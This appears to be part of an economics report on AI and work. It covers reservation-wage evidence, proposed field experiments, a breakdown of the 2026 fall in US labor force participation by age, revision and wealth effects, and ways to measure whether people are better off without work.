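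The pay varied at random. Some applicants, for example, chose between 25 hours at $18 and 30 hours at $15. Both jobs pay $450 a week, so anyone who picked the longer one was willing to work five more hours for no extra pay. Other applicants were offered up to $28 for each extra hour, or $27 to $35 for each hour above 40, for which US law requires overtime pay. The share who chose the longer job at each rate shows how much people value the time they would give up.

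Unemployed applicants valued their time at about $5 an hour when the choice was between five and ten hours of work a week, at $12 to $15 between 30 and 40 hours, and at about $22 just above 40. Averaged over a 40-hour week, they valued it at about $8 an hour, or 58% of the $13.93 that Mas and Pallais predicted they could earn. A full-time job would pay the average applicant $557 a week for time she valued at $323, so she would be $234 a week worse off without it.

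Other costs of working reduce that loss. Mas and Pallais add commuting, lost benefits and child care, and put the total cost of working at 72% of what the worker produces after tax. If employers pay workers almost everything they produce, the figure is 87%. On any of these estimates, being out of work would leave the average applicant worse off, but by much less than her whole wage.

People place a low value on the first few hours they give up to work, which matters when AI cuts pay. At $8 an hour, the average applicant would still want to work about 20 hours if an employer offered a job that short. Someone who turns down a full-time job at that wage may therefore want a part-time one, so surveys and job offers should include a part-time option.

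Mas and Pallais also gave a national sample of hourly workers imaginary choices of the same kind and got 61%, compared with 58% in the experiment. This is encouraging for surveys, although the two groups were different people considering different jobs. Choosing between two specific jobs is also easier than naming the lowest wage one would accept. A survey could therefore offer each person an imaginary job at a random wage and ask whether they would take it. Every applicant in the experiment was looking for work, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have stopped looking.

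Pride and social pressure can make people refuse work they would like to have. Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy, in *Coordination Without Organization*, arranged for employers in 183 Indian labor markets to offer farm jobs below the prevailing wage. When other workers could see their choice, 1.8% of workers accepted. When the choice was private, the working paper reports that 26% accepted, while *Labor Rationing* gives 18% for a 10% wage cut. If an interviewer asks a former lawyer about warehouse work in front of his family, he may say no to a job he would accept in private. Letting people answer alone and online would help.

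Researchers can misclassify people who misjudge how much they could earn. Suppose the bookkeeper, who would work for $15 an hour, has not looked for a job in a year and still thinks she could earn $25. Her answers give a reservation raise of 0.6, so researchers conclude that she is willing to work but nobody will hire her. If the best offer she could get is $12, the true figure is 1.25, and she is not working because pay has fallen below what she would accept. Researchers can catch this error by replacing people's guesses with the pay of recently hired workers who have similar skills and experience.

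Adaptation is harder to correct for. A person who has stopped wanting her old job after years without it would refuse it as H and I do, although her unearned income has not risen. Interviewing people soon after they leave, and repeatedly after that, makes such a change of mind visible. Average answers also change quickly. *Workers Open to Lower Wage Amid Perceived Decline in Labor Market* (PYMNTS, 2025) reports that the average reservation wage in the New York Fed's survey fell from $82,135 in December 2024 to $74,236 in the next round four months later. That drop of nearly 10% could reflect a weaker job market or just a different mix of respondents, so a single round is a poor basis for judgment.

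Real offers remove the temptation to give a flattering answer, but people's choices can still be distorted. *Valuing the Time of the Self-Employed* found that farming households in Kenya made inconsistent choices when exchanging time for cash, partly because they disliked losses more than they valued equal gains. Accepting an offer also shows only that a person is willing to work. Breza and colleagues point out that a researcher who offers someone a job has done the searching for them, and has not shown that an ordinary employer would consider them qualified.

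### An experiment in an occupation exposed to AI

The simplest experiment would be to offer real jobs, at randomly chosen pay, to people who have left an occupation. Suppose 30% accept at the current pay for new hires and 70% accept at the old pay. Then about 30% were waiting for an offer, 40% left or stayed away because pay had fallen, and 30% would not return on the old terms, the same proportions as in the ten-person example. The jobs would have to last a year or more, because some people would enjoy a month of work without wanting a career, and others would not give up benefits or move house for a temporary job. A public job guarantee would be a much larger test of the same kind.

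Hiring workers away, as in Odisha, would also show whether employers wanted the people who remained. But the design depends on features of village labor that most office work lacks. Village jobs lasted one to three days, so wages could respond within a week. A company that reviews salaries once a year might leave pay unchanged for months even if it could not find anyone to hire. The villages were also fairly separate labor markets, whereas a translator in Ohio competes with translators elsewhere.

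Freelance work sold through online platforms comes closest to those conditions. Contracts are short, prices change often and the platform records who gets each job. Researchers could treat each language pair or type of writing as a separate market, as long as few people work in several of them. Platforms have allowed such research before. *Reservation Wages and Workers' Valuation of Job Flexibility* used a field experiment at Uber and records of drivers' decisions to estimate the drivers' reservation wages.

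The cost would be high for salaried occupations. Suppose a study covers 60 cities with 400 workers each, and researchers hire 24% of the workers in half the cities. They would employ 2,880 people. At $5,000 a month each, wages would cost $14 million for one month and $86 million for six. The six-month total is more than twice what the trial by Vivalt and colleagues paid out over three years. The employees' work might recover some of the cost, but only if it did not compete with the local employers under study.

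With AI, an employer who loses workers may also buy more software instead of raising pay or hiring someone else, a problem the Indian study did not face. If software can do the job at a fixed cost, that cost limits how high wages can go, so they may stay the same even though nobody was waiting for work.

| After researchers hire workers away | Jobs were rationed | Nobody was waiting, and AI cannot replace workers | Nobody was waiting, and AI can replace workers at a fixed cost |
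|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Unchanged | Rise | Unchanged |
| Total employment, without the researchers' jobs | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |
| Employment of the workers who remain | Rises | Rises a little, because of higher pay | Unchanged |

The researchers therefore cannot detect rationing from wages alone in an occupation whose work AI can do. They would have to show that other people took over the jobs. They would also need to track vacancies, because a firm that keeps pay frozen and cannot find staff would produce the results in the last column, except that its jobs would stay open.

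The researchers would also have to find out where the replacements came from. If they had been unemployed or had given up looking for work, the experiment would have uncovered displacement. If they had left jobs in other occupations, the shortage would have moved to those occupations, and the researchers would need to study it there. They should also repeat the experiment as AI improves, because the Indian villages went from a surplus of workers to a shortage within a year.

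## The fall in US labor force participation in 2026, worked through

In July 2026, 61.4% of Americans aged 16 and over were working or looking for work, down from 62.4% in December. Apart from the pandemic years, that was the lowest rate since 1976. More than half of the fall came from a correction to the population estimates behind the survey and from the aging of the population. Some commentators concluded that job seekers were giving up, which would make the fall largely involuntary. Others thought a booming stock market was letting older people retire, which would make it largely voluntary. Both groups wrongly assumed that about one adult in a hundred had stopped working or looking for work.

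### Taking out the change in the population

The overall participation rate is an average across age groups with very different rates. In June 2026 it was 83.3% for people of prime age and 19.0% for people aged 65 and over. The overall rate therefore falls when older people become a larger share of the population, even if participation at each age stays the same.

In the Current Population Survey, the share aged 65 and over usually rises by about 0.04 percentage points a month, but in January 2026 it jumped by 0.62 points. The survey weights its answers to match the Census Bureau's population estimates by age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity. Every January the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new estimates without revising earlier months' figures. Its *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) explains that the latest estimates used new demographic detail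 from the 2020 census and lower figures for net migration. They contained fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women aged 65 and over.

To measure the effect, the Bureau recalculated the December 2025 results with the new weights. This lowered the estimated labor force by 1.4 million and the participation rate by 0.4 percentage points, although no one's survey answers had changed.

The economist Alexander Bick separates this revision from real changes in the St. Louis Fed's *What’s Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026). Let *p* be an age group's participation rate, *s* its share of the population and *P* the overall rate. A bar means the average of the December and June values, and each sum runs over four age groups:

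Δ*P* = Σ *s̄* Δ*p* + Σ (*p̄* − *P̄*) Δ*s*(revision) + Σ (*p̄* − *P̄*) Δ*s*(trend).

The first sum measures the effect of changes in each group's participation rate. The second measures the effect of January's jump in the population shares beyond their 2025 trend, and the third measures the effect of ordinary aging. The formula multiplies each change in share by the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate, because growth in a group whose rate equals the overall rate would not change the overall rate.

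The last two columns of the table apply the formula to Bick's figures for December 2025 to June 2026.

| Age group | Participation rate, June | Change in rate (points) | Share of population, June | Change in share (points) | Effect of changed rate on total (points) | Effect of changed share on total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 55.2% | −0.27 | 14.4% | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 25–54 | 83.3% | −0.47 | 47.3% | −0.55 | −0.22 | −0.12 |
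| 55–64 | 66.2% | −0.68 | 14.7% | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| 65 and over | 19.0% | +0.13 | 23.6% | +0.84 | +0.03 | −0.36 |
| All | 61.6% | −0.82 | 100% | – | −0.33 | −0.49 |

People aged 65 and over became slightly more likely to participate, yet they lowered the overall rate by about as much as prime-age people did, because there were more of them. Of the 0.49 points due to changed shares, Bick attributes 0.35 to the January revision and 0.14 to ordinary aging. (The official rate fell by 0.90 points. His total is smaller because he adjusts each age group for the seasons separately.)

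The other 0.33 points represent about 900,000 people. Up to May, changes within age groups had lowered the rate by only 0.09 points. Nearly all the rest came in June, when the prime-age rate dropped by about 0.6 points. Outside the early pandemic, there had not been a one-month drop that large since January 1968. But prime-age participation had been climbing since late summer 2025, and the drop returned it to about where it had been for most of 2023 to 2025.

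Even the 0.33 points may include some of the revision's effect. The Bureau's unrounded counts imply that the new weights lowered the December rate by 0.46 points, compared with Bick's estimate of 0.35. His method captures only shifts between four broad age groups, but the revision also changed the mix of men and women, and of younger and older people, within those groups.

Employ America, a research group, reached a similar result with narrower age groups and a longer window. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the participation rate fell by about 0.80 points. Changes in the age mix explain 0.55 points of that fall, lower participation among people aged 65 and over explains 0.11, and the remaining 0.14 or so comes from people under 65. The two analyses differ on whether people over 65 became more or less likely to work, but the first covers six months of seasonally adjusted data and Employ America's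 covers a full year of unadjusted data.

Over longer periods the age mix matters even more. Bick calculates that changes in the age mix would have lowered participation by 1.7 points between June 2019 and June 2026, more than the actual fall of 1.5 points. In *Trends in Labor Force Participation and Unemployment, 1976-2024*, Hornstein and Kudlyak (2026) divide the population into 44 groups by age, gender and education, and find that aging and rising education explain most of the long-run movement.

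### What was left by November

Bick wrote in early August that the next few jobs reports would show whether June's drop was a correction or the start of something worse. The overall rate reached its low of 61.4% in July and recovered to 61.9% in October. In November it was 61.8%, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics described as little changed since January.

Between November 2025 and November 2026, the official rate fell by 0.64 percentage points. Subtracting 0.46 for the revision leaves 0.18. Bick estimates that ordinary aging lowers the rate by about 0.25 points a year, which is more than enough to account for the rest. On average, then, people of a given age were about as likely to be in the labor force as a year earlier. Using Bick's smaller figure for the revision leaves an unexplained fall of only 0.04 points.

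In news coverage, however, Rainey reported that the labor force had shrunk by 178,000 in November and by 1 million in a year. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, objects that the yearly figure compares numbers from before and after the revision. On a consistent basis, the labor force grew by 337,000 over the year. The monthly figure is too small to mean much, because the Bureau needs a change of about 650,000 in this survey's employment count before it can rule out chance.

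Berger's consistent figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. The Bureau multiplies each earlier month's labor force by the ratio of the new population estimate to the old one, and then by a correction for the changed mix of people. It calculates the correction from the December 2025 data:

169,306 / (170,723 × 274,585 / 274,816) = 0.9925.

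The new mix therefore lowers the labor force by about 0.75% in every month back to April 2020. The error was probably smaller in the earlier years, so the series is unreliable for those years. But assuming a constant error makes little difference to a comparison that starts in November 2025, a month before the Bureau measured the error. A bigger risk comes from the new population estimates that the Census Bureau is about to publish, which Berger warns could show that the labor force did shrink after all.

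Berger reports that 80.7% of prime-age people had a job in November. If their unemployment rate was close to the 3.2% for everyone aged 25 and over, about 83.4% of them were in the labor force. By that estimate, prime-age participation had stopped falling but was still below its December level of 83.8%. Since total participation was stable, other age groups must have made up the difference.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' October tables show that participation among Hispanic people rose from 66.0% in June to 68.0% in October, while among everyone else it was 60.5% in both months. Hispanic people make up about a fifth of the adult population and account for essentially the whole recovery from the summer dip. A stock market boom or office software is unlikely to have pushed one ethnic group out of the labor force and brought it back within months. Immigration enforcement could explain the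 pattern, by keeping people away from work or making them reluctant to answer a government survey, and so could sampling error. The pattern is only suggestive, since the people who returned by October may not be the ones who left in June.

### Are older people retiring early?

The participation rate for everyone aged 55 and over fell from 37.9% in December to 36.9% in July. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, presented this as baby boomers "leaving their jobs in droves" after record stock market gains. Diane Swonk, chief economist at KPMG US, told Scheid that equity gains had gone mostly to baby boomers and had probably sped up their retirements.

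The economist Jed Kolko disagrees, according to Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data* (2026). He finds that the fall reflects boomers moving into the older part of the 55-and-over group, not a rise in early retirement. Someone who turns 65 stays in that group but enters an age range in which fewer than one in five people work. Axios' *Fewer and fewer older Americans are working* (2026) notes that the largest group of boomers is now aged 65 to 69.

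Bick's figures largely support Kolko. They imply that participation among people aged 55 and over fell by 0.79 points between December and June. The growing share of over-65s would have lowered the rate by about 0.60 points even if people aged 55 to 64 and people over 65 had each kept their December participation rates. Only about 0.19 points came from changes in behavior, all of it among people aged 55 to 64.

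Early retirement has played a bigger part in the decline in participation since 2020. Fang, Mohnen and Lee (2025), in a post for the Atlanta Fed, find that participation among older Americans has fallen because of aging and because more people have retired than the pre-pandemic pattern would predict. Scheid reports that the participation rate for people aged 65 and over is 2.3 percentage points lower than before the pandemic. But this shortfall built up over six years, so it cannot explain a sudden fall in 2026.

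### Testing the stock market explanation

Adam Shapiro, a vice president at the San Francisco Fed, proposed the most careful version of the wealth explanation. In a Fortune article, *The stock market may be doing so well that it's causing more...*, Ma (2026) quotes his "hunch" that record share prices are at least partly responsible for falling participation among people 55 and over. If he is right, and if expectations about AI account for much of the rally, this would be a small, early example of the income effect that Chandar predicts.

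The explanation has to account for the fall of 0.68 points among people aged 55 to 64, which is about 275,000 people. The American lottery estimate is that employment falls by 3.7 points for each $100,000 of wealth. To produce a fall of 0.68 points, people in this age group would need to have gained

(0.68 / 3.7) × $100,000 = about $18,400 each, on average.

Actual gains were probably larger. Federal Reserve figures imply that American households owned about $56 trillion of shares and funds in late 2025, not counting pensions and retirement accounts. According to Ma, the S&P 500 rose by 13.5% between the start of 2026 and early August. A similar rise in those holdings would have made households $7.6 trillion richer. People aged 55 to 69 have 41.6% of household wealth. If they own the same proportion of the shares and funds, their part of the gain would be about $3.1 trillion, an average of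 $52,000 for each of roughly 60 million people.

Most of them received far less than the average. The next table assumes that shares are distributed as unequally within this age group as in the whole country. It uses the lottery estimates for high, average and low incomes, and for the richest 1% it uses the weaker response of people who won more than $1 million.

| People aged 55–69, by wealth | Rough gain per person | Predicted fall in the group's employment rate (points) | Contribution to the total (points) |
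|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | $2.6 million | 26 | 0.26 |
| Next 9% | $220,000 | 5.1 | 0.46 |
| Next 40% | $14,000 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Poorer half | $600 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| All | $52,000 | – | 0.95 |

The predicted fall is larger than the actual one, so the ceiling does not rule out Shapiro's hunch. But part of the gain should not count, because shareholders expect prices to rise in most years and will have planned for it. If they had expected a 4% rise by August, only about 70% of the gain was unexpected, and the predicted fall shrinks to about 0.7 points. Taxes on the gains would shrink the predicted fall further, while gains in retirement accounts and house prices would increase it, especially for the middle groups.

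The explanation fits the size of the fall better than its timing. Share prices had been rising for years (the S&P 500 has more than doubled since early 2021), but most of the change within age groups came in one month. Cautious people would also wait to see whether a paper gain lasted, which should have spread their retirements over a longer period. Bick points out that monthly moves of about 0.6 points have happened before in this age group, most recently in early 2025, because the survey interviews fewer people of these ages.

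This test provides little support for the explanation, because the explanation also passes it for prime-age adults, and few would argue that people in their thirties retired on their investments in June. The same method gives prime-age adults an average gain of about $15,000, and by the lottery estimate a gain of only $12,700 would explain their 0.47-point fall in participation.

The best check would be who left. If the table is right, about three quarters of the extra leavers came from the richest tenth. The calculation would be wrong if most of them were warehouse workers and shop assistants with few investments.

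In the same post, Shapiro gave slow hiring as a second reason. The hiring rate, the number of people hired in a month as a share of employment, is below 4%, so finding a new job takes a long time. He thinks some older people are "likely just retiring instead of searching to find a new job."

A 61-year-old who loses her job may retire because she expects the search for another to take eight months. Her savings make retirement possible, but she would have kept the job if she could, so greater wealth is not why she stopped working.

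The Current Population Survey interviews the same households in several months, so researchers could use it to partly separate people like her from those who resigned because their shares had risen. If wealth is the main cause, more people should move straight from a job into retirement. If slow hiring is the main cause, more should retire after a layoff or a period of unemployment.

Slow wage growth is some evidence against the wealth explanation. Aditya Bhave, an economist at Bank of America, noted in Scheid's article that the shortage of workers was not yet pushing wages up. Hourly pay grew more slowly than prices in the year to November. Joseph Brusuelas, the chief economist at the consulting firm RSM, accepts that some people retired on their gains but thinks they are too few to explain the unusually large fall in labor supply. According to Ma, Brusuelas puts more weight on aging and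 the immigration crackdown.

### Immigration, discouragement and AI

Immigrants are more likely than other adults to be of prime age, so lower immigration reduces the share of adults in the age group most likely to work. Some of this effect is already in the January revision. The Atlanta Fed (2025) found that participation fell in 2025 partly because foreign-born people had become a smaller share of the population and partly because those who remained had become less likely to participate. The second change would appear in Bick's calculation as a change within age groups. It could reflect fear of immigration enforcement, the loss of permission to work or a different mix of immigrants, none of which is chosen leisure or displacement by AI.

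The survey is badly suited to measuring this. Its weights do not account for where people were born, and it has no question about legal status. If immigrants leave the country or stop responding, the survey gives more weight to other people of the same age, sex, race and ethnicity, whose working lives may be different.

Discouragement fits the data poorly. If people were giving up on finding work, more of those outside the labor force should say they want a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6.2 million such people in December 2025, 6.0 million in June, when participation dropped, and about 5.5 million in November. The count of discouraged workers fell to 328,000 in November, and the number of people working part-time because they could not get full-time hours fell from 5.3 million to 4.5 million over the same eleven months. The unemployment rate also fell. The want-a-job question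 can miss people whose potential wage has fallen, but it would be odd for all of these measures to fall if many frustrated job seekers were leaving the labor force.

AI could have lowered participation without much discouragement if people left before they lost their jobs. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that some older workers are retiring to avoid AI's disruption of their work, but describes these departures as minor compared with demographic change. Fortune (2026) reported that government, health care, education and construction had rapidly aging workforces and too few new entrants to replace retirees, and that AI was doing little to close the gap. In New Mexico, 39.2% of physicians are over 60.

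Firms adopt AI gradually, so one would also not expect it to cause a sudden drop in prime-age participation that stopped after a month or two. AI may still be harming workers in ways the participation rate does not reflect, and three studies of hiring and employment suggest that demand for some workers has weakened.

### Is demand for workers weakening?

A San Francisco Fed study, which Ma summarizes, finds that job-finding rates have declined since January 2023 for unemployed people and people outside the labor force, which is unusual in a growing economy. Among the unemployed, the decline is particularly large for college graduates, who normally find work quickly even in weak markets. The researchers think the slowdown may reflect "structural forces" rather than an ordinary downturn.

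Slower job-finding can coexist with low unemployment if fewer people lose or leave their jobs. Let *x* be the share of workers who become unemployed each month and *f* the share of unemployed people who find work. If nobody enters or leaves the labor force, the unemployment rate settles at

*x* / (*x* + *f*).

With *x* at 1.2% and *f* at 27%, unemployment is 4.3%. If *x* drops to 1.0% and *f* to 24%, unemployment falls to 4.0%, even though people who lose their jobs take longer to find new ones. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how unemployment could fall while workers face the search costs that Shapiro describes.

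AI probably did not start this decline. In January 2023, ChatGPT had been out for only two months, and few firms had reorganized work around it. Other possible causes are the Federal Reserve's steep interest rate increases in 2022 and many companies' heavy hiring during the recovery from the pandemic. The rate for people outside the labor force also fell partly because a larger share of them are now in their seventies and not looking for work. Aging cannot explain the decline among unemployed graduates, so that decline is the stronger evidence of weak demand.

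The second study, a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios's article on the report, *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring people rather than laying them off, and names AI as a possible cause.

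The 700,000 is an observed fall, but the other 800,000 missing jobs are growth that the trend predicted but that did not happen, so the size of the gap depends on whether the trend would have continued. An aging population and lower immigration would have slowed job growth even without AI. Some recent official figures also show gains rather than losses. Professional and business services, a largely white-collar sector, added 269,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, although financial activities lost 129,000 between May 2025 and November 2026.

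The number of missing jobs also doesn't show how many people left the labor force. If 1.5 million people had left for lack of white-collar work, participation would be about 0.5 percentage points lower. The past year's data rule out an effect of that size, and Bick finds that participation within age groups has risen on balance since 2019. So most of the people who would have held these jobs are probably working elsewhere, looking for work or studying.

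The third study concerns young workers, who should be the first to suffer when employers stop hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The first version, from August 2025, found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work instead of assisting the worker, and pay changed little.

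This is the best of the three studies for identifying AI's effect, because it compares workers in the same firms. A fall in a firm's sales, or a rise in its borrowing costs, should affect its exposed and unexposed jobs alike. The comparison is less able to rule out changes that hit junior office staff in particular. A firm that hired too many young programmers in 2021 might stop recruiting them in 2023 regardless of what AI could do. Payroll records also do not show what happened to the people who were not hired, and the first version's data end a year before the 2026 fall.

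The national survey shows no large withdrawal by young people. Participation among those aged 16 to 24 fell by 0.27 points between December and June. That is about 107,000 people, and it accounts for 0.04 points of the overall decline. Among teenagers, participation rose from 35.4% in June to 36.7% in October. These figures are compatible with the payroll study because the most exposed occupations employ only some young workers, and those who don't get an office job may take another kind of job or keep looking.

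### A verdict by age group

| Age group | Most likely reading | Confidence | Data that would change or confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | They lowered the overall rate because their share of the population grew, mainly through the January revision | High | New Census population estimates |
| 55–64 | Some mix of survey noise, retirement on market gains, and retirement after a job loss; the shares are unknown | Low | Records linking wealth, layoffs and retirement for the same people |
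| 25–54 | A real but small fall that had stopped by November, with immigration a likelier cause than wealth or AI | Moderate | Participation by birthplace and sex, on a consistent population basis |
| 16–24 | Little withdrawal from the labor force, but weaker hiring in jobs exposed to AI | Moderate on hiring, low on how much AI caused | Records that follow graduates into whatever they do instead |

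The 2026 fall is therefore not evidence that Americans have begun to choose leisure on a large scale, or that AI has driven large numbers of them out of the labor force. The strongest case for voluntary withdrawal covers at most 275,000 people aged 55 to 64, and slow hiring may have pushed some of them out. The evidence for displacement by AI is strongest among young people, but most of them are still in the labor force.

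The Bureau's consistent series has no breakdown by age, so nobody can use it to check the prime-age result directly. The monthly survey does not measure wealth or record whether retirees would take their old jobs back. If researchers had both facts for even a few thousand people who left work in 2026, they could test Shapiro's hunch properly.

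## Measuring whether people are better or worse off without work

The reason people stopped working does not show how they fared afterward. A 61-year-old who retires after a layoff may come to enjoy retirement, and a man who resigned because his shares had doubled may miss his job. Economists measure the effect of leaving work in money, while psychologists and doctors look at satisfaction, mood and health. These measures can give conflicting results, and some make displacement look like a gain.

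### What a lost job costs in money

The woman in the earlier example has $1,000 a month of unearned income and a job that pays $3,000. Working is as bad for her as having her consumption halved. If the job disappears, she loses $3,000 in pay but gets her time back, so she is worse off by less than $3,000.

We can measure her loss by the monthly payment that would restore her welfare while she stays out of work, which economists call the compensating variation. With the job, she was as well off as she would be with $2,000 a month and no job. She now has $1,000 a month, so she needs another $1,000.

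Another measure is the largest wage cut she would have accepted to keep the job. Her reservation wage is $1,000, so that cut is $2,000. The equivalent variation of losing the job is therefore -$2,000, which is negative because she is worse off.

The two figures differ because she has less to spend when she is out of work, so each dollar matters more to her then. Losing the job cuts her living standard in half, from the equivalent of $2,000 to $1,000. Restoring it while she is out of work means doubling her $1,000, which takes another $1,000. Making her equally worse off while she has the job means halving the $4,000 she then consumes, a cut of $2,000.

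| Event | Change in monthly income | Compensating variation | Equivalent variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her job disappears | −$3,000 | −$1,000 | −$2,000 |
| Her job disappears and she receives a $500 dividend | −$2,500 | −$500 | −$1,000 |
| Her job disappears and she receives a $1,500 dividend | −$1,500 | +$500 | +$1,000 |
| She receives a $3,000 dividend and quits | $0 | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |

She ends up out of work in every row and her income never rises, but she is better off in the last two rows. The two measures always agree on whether an individual has gained or lost.

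The equivalent variation is easier to estimate. For a job that a person either has or doesn't have, it is the gap between the wage and the reservation wage, which researchers can ask people to state. Mas and Pallais's figure of $234 a week for the average job applicant is one such estimate. The compensating variation is more useful for setting a benefit. A payment of $1,000 a month would make up for the woman's loss, while $2,000 would leave her better off than when she worked.

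Adding up such sums across people can hide serious harm. In the earlier example of a town of 100 households, AI raised the income of ten shareholding households from $50,000 to $200,000 each, while 20 workers lost $50,000 jobs. Suppose savings and relatives keep the 20 workers' households at $25,000 each. Leaving aside the value of free time, the shareholders gain $1.5 million and the workers lose $500,000, so the town seems to be $1 million better off.

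But life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, according to Stevenson in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, so equal percentage changes matter about equally to rich and poor people. On that scale, ten fourfold increases cancel 20 halvings, so the town's average satisfaction would not change even though a fifth of its households had lost half their living standard. An analyst should therefore report how many people lost and how much, as well as the total.

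### Counting free time as a benefit

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality in one measure of a country's welfare. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, and ask what fraction of American consumption would make life as a random American equally attractive. In the simplest version, a year of life has a utility of

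*ū* + ln(*C*) + *v*(*ℓ*),

where *C* is consumption, *ℓ* is the share of waking time not spent working, and *ū* is a constant that sets the value of being alive. If two situations differ only in consumption and leisure, the ratio of welfare in the new one to welfare in the old one, λ, is given by

ln λ = ln(*C*<sub>new</sub>/*C*<sub>old</sub>) + *v*(*ℓ*<sub>new</sub>) − *v*(*ℓ*<sub>old</sub>).

In the full measure, longer lives raise λ, and inequality in consumption or working hours lowers it. In 2005, consumption per person in France was 60% of the American level. But the French worked 535 hours a year per person, compared with 877 in the United States. They also lived about three years longer and had less inequality. Jones and Klenow put French welfare at 92% of the American level.

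This is an equivalent variation expressed as a proportion. For the woman who loses her job, λ is 0.5 whichever way we calculate it, because halving $4,000 and doubling $1,000 both change the amount by a factor of two.

The difficulty for judging AI is the definition of leisure. Jones and Klenow's *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* (2016) starts with 16 waking hours a day, or 5,840 a year, and counts every hour not worked as leisure. Filling in job applications counts the same as a holiday. With their main assumptions about preferences,

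*v*(*ℓ*) = −7.1 × (hours worked / 5,840)².

A full-time job of 2,000 hours a year therefore lowers utility by 0.83, and losing it multiplies welfare by *e*^0.83, or 2.3, if consumption stays the same. Consumption would have to fall by more than 57% for the measure to show a loss. Someone who lost her job and half her consumption would appear to be 15% better off.

The same formula applies to Tabarrok's two ways of cutting work by 40%. Suppose everyone starts at 2,000 hours and consumption does not change. If everyone moves to a three-day week, or 1,200 hours, measured welfare rises by 70%. If 40% of people lose their jobs and the rest work as before, it rises by 40%. The formula ranks the three-day week higher because long hours are disproportionately tiring, but it still counts mass unemployment as a large improvement. Even if people without jobs consumed only half as much as workers, with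 total consumption unchanged, measured welfare would rise by about 32%.

Jones and Klenow designed their measure to compare whole countries, and they acknowledge that it gives everyone the same preferences. They infer the value of leisure from an average American of prime working age, who they assume can work as much as she likes. Someone who keeps looking for a job that would only double her consumption evidently values her free time less than the formula assumes, though other people might prefer to have no job and consume half as much.

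An analyst could calculate λ twice, once with free time at full value and once with unwanted free time at zero. For the worker who lost half her consumption, the result ranges from a gain of 15% to a loss of 50%. Data on reservation wages could narrow that range.

### What happens to spending

Spending can be used to check whether people are better or worse off without work, without putting a value on their free time. *The retirement-consumption puzzle and involuntary early retirement* (Smith, 2006) compared British men who retired early because of ill health or redundancy with men who retired voluntarily. Spending on food fell significantly only among those who retired involuntarily.

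In *The Retirement Consumption Puzzle*, Hurd and Rohwedder followed the same people's total spending over time and found only small declines at retirement. People with little wealth cut back more, mainly because many of them had retired early in poor health. A small average decline can hide a large decline among people who were forced to retire. For example, if spending falls by 4% on average, but only the quarter of retirees who were forced out cut back, that quarter's spending has fallen by 16%.

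Spending can fall somewhat even when people are happy to leave work. Retired people no longer pay to commute, and they have time to compare prices and cook. They may also accept a lower income in exchange for free time. If the woman in the example receives a dividend of $2,500 a month, she quits and is much better off, even though her spending falls by 12.5% to $3,500. With her preferences, a dividend could lead her to quit and cut her spending by as much as 25%. If her job disappears and she gets no dividend, her spending eventually falls by 75%.

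A 10% drop in spending after leaving work is weak evidence of harm, but a 40% drop would be hard to explain as a choice. The best benchmark is the spending of people of similar age and wealth who retired when they planned to.

Spending can also stay high for a while after a real loss. Suppose a woman with $12,000 in savings loses her job and cuts her spending from $4,000 to $3,000 a month. With no other income, she can keep this up for four months, so a survey in the third month would find that she had cut back by only a quarter. Researchers need to follow people for at least a year, and longer if they have large savings or long-lasting benefits.

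### Life satisfaction and daily mood

Measures of income and spending leave out what people get from a job besides pay. In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues find that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and mental health by more than the loss of income can explain. The harm grows the longer a person is out of work.

Some research finds that, averaged over the day, unemployed people feel about as good as people with jobs, although they are much less satisfied with their lives. Many people do not enjoy working, and the unemployed can spend that time on something more pleasant. Suppose an employed man rates his mood at 5 out of 10 during eight hours of work and 7 during eight hours of free time, for an average of 6. An unemployed man who rates his mood at 6 for all 16 waking hours has the same average, even though he enjoys his free time less.

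Surveys should therefore ask about both mood and life satisfaction, since asking only about mood could show no harm from a wave of displacement, while asking only about life satisfaction would miss the relief of escaping a dull job. They should also keep asking both questions after people return to work. Chan and colleagues cite an American study that found no lasting damage to wellbeing after re-employment, but a later German study using the same methods found effects lasting at least five years.

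Most people adapt well to retirement. More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through the transition, about 70% reported little change in wellbeing, 25% reported a decline followed by a recovery, and 5% reported an improvement. The study included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so its results are probably better than they would be for all retirees.

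Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced to retire, for example by poor health, the loss of a job or the need to care for someone. Their wellbeing declines much as it does for unemployed people. Voluntary retirees report better physical and mental health than involuntary ones, even after researchers account for prior health, income and type of job.

Mothers show a similar pattern. In another study that Chan and colleagues review, stay-at-home mothers who wanted a job had the poorest adjustment, worse even than mothers who worked mainly because they needed the money and would have preferred to be at home.

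Income is more closely tied to life satisfaction than to a sense of purpose. Stevenson reports that people in poor countries are more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives have an important purpose or meaning, partly because they are more religious. In Japan, people with higher incomes report slightly more purpose, but volunteering and community life matter much more. A generous AI dividend could therefore raise satisfaction without replacing the purpose some people found at work.

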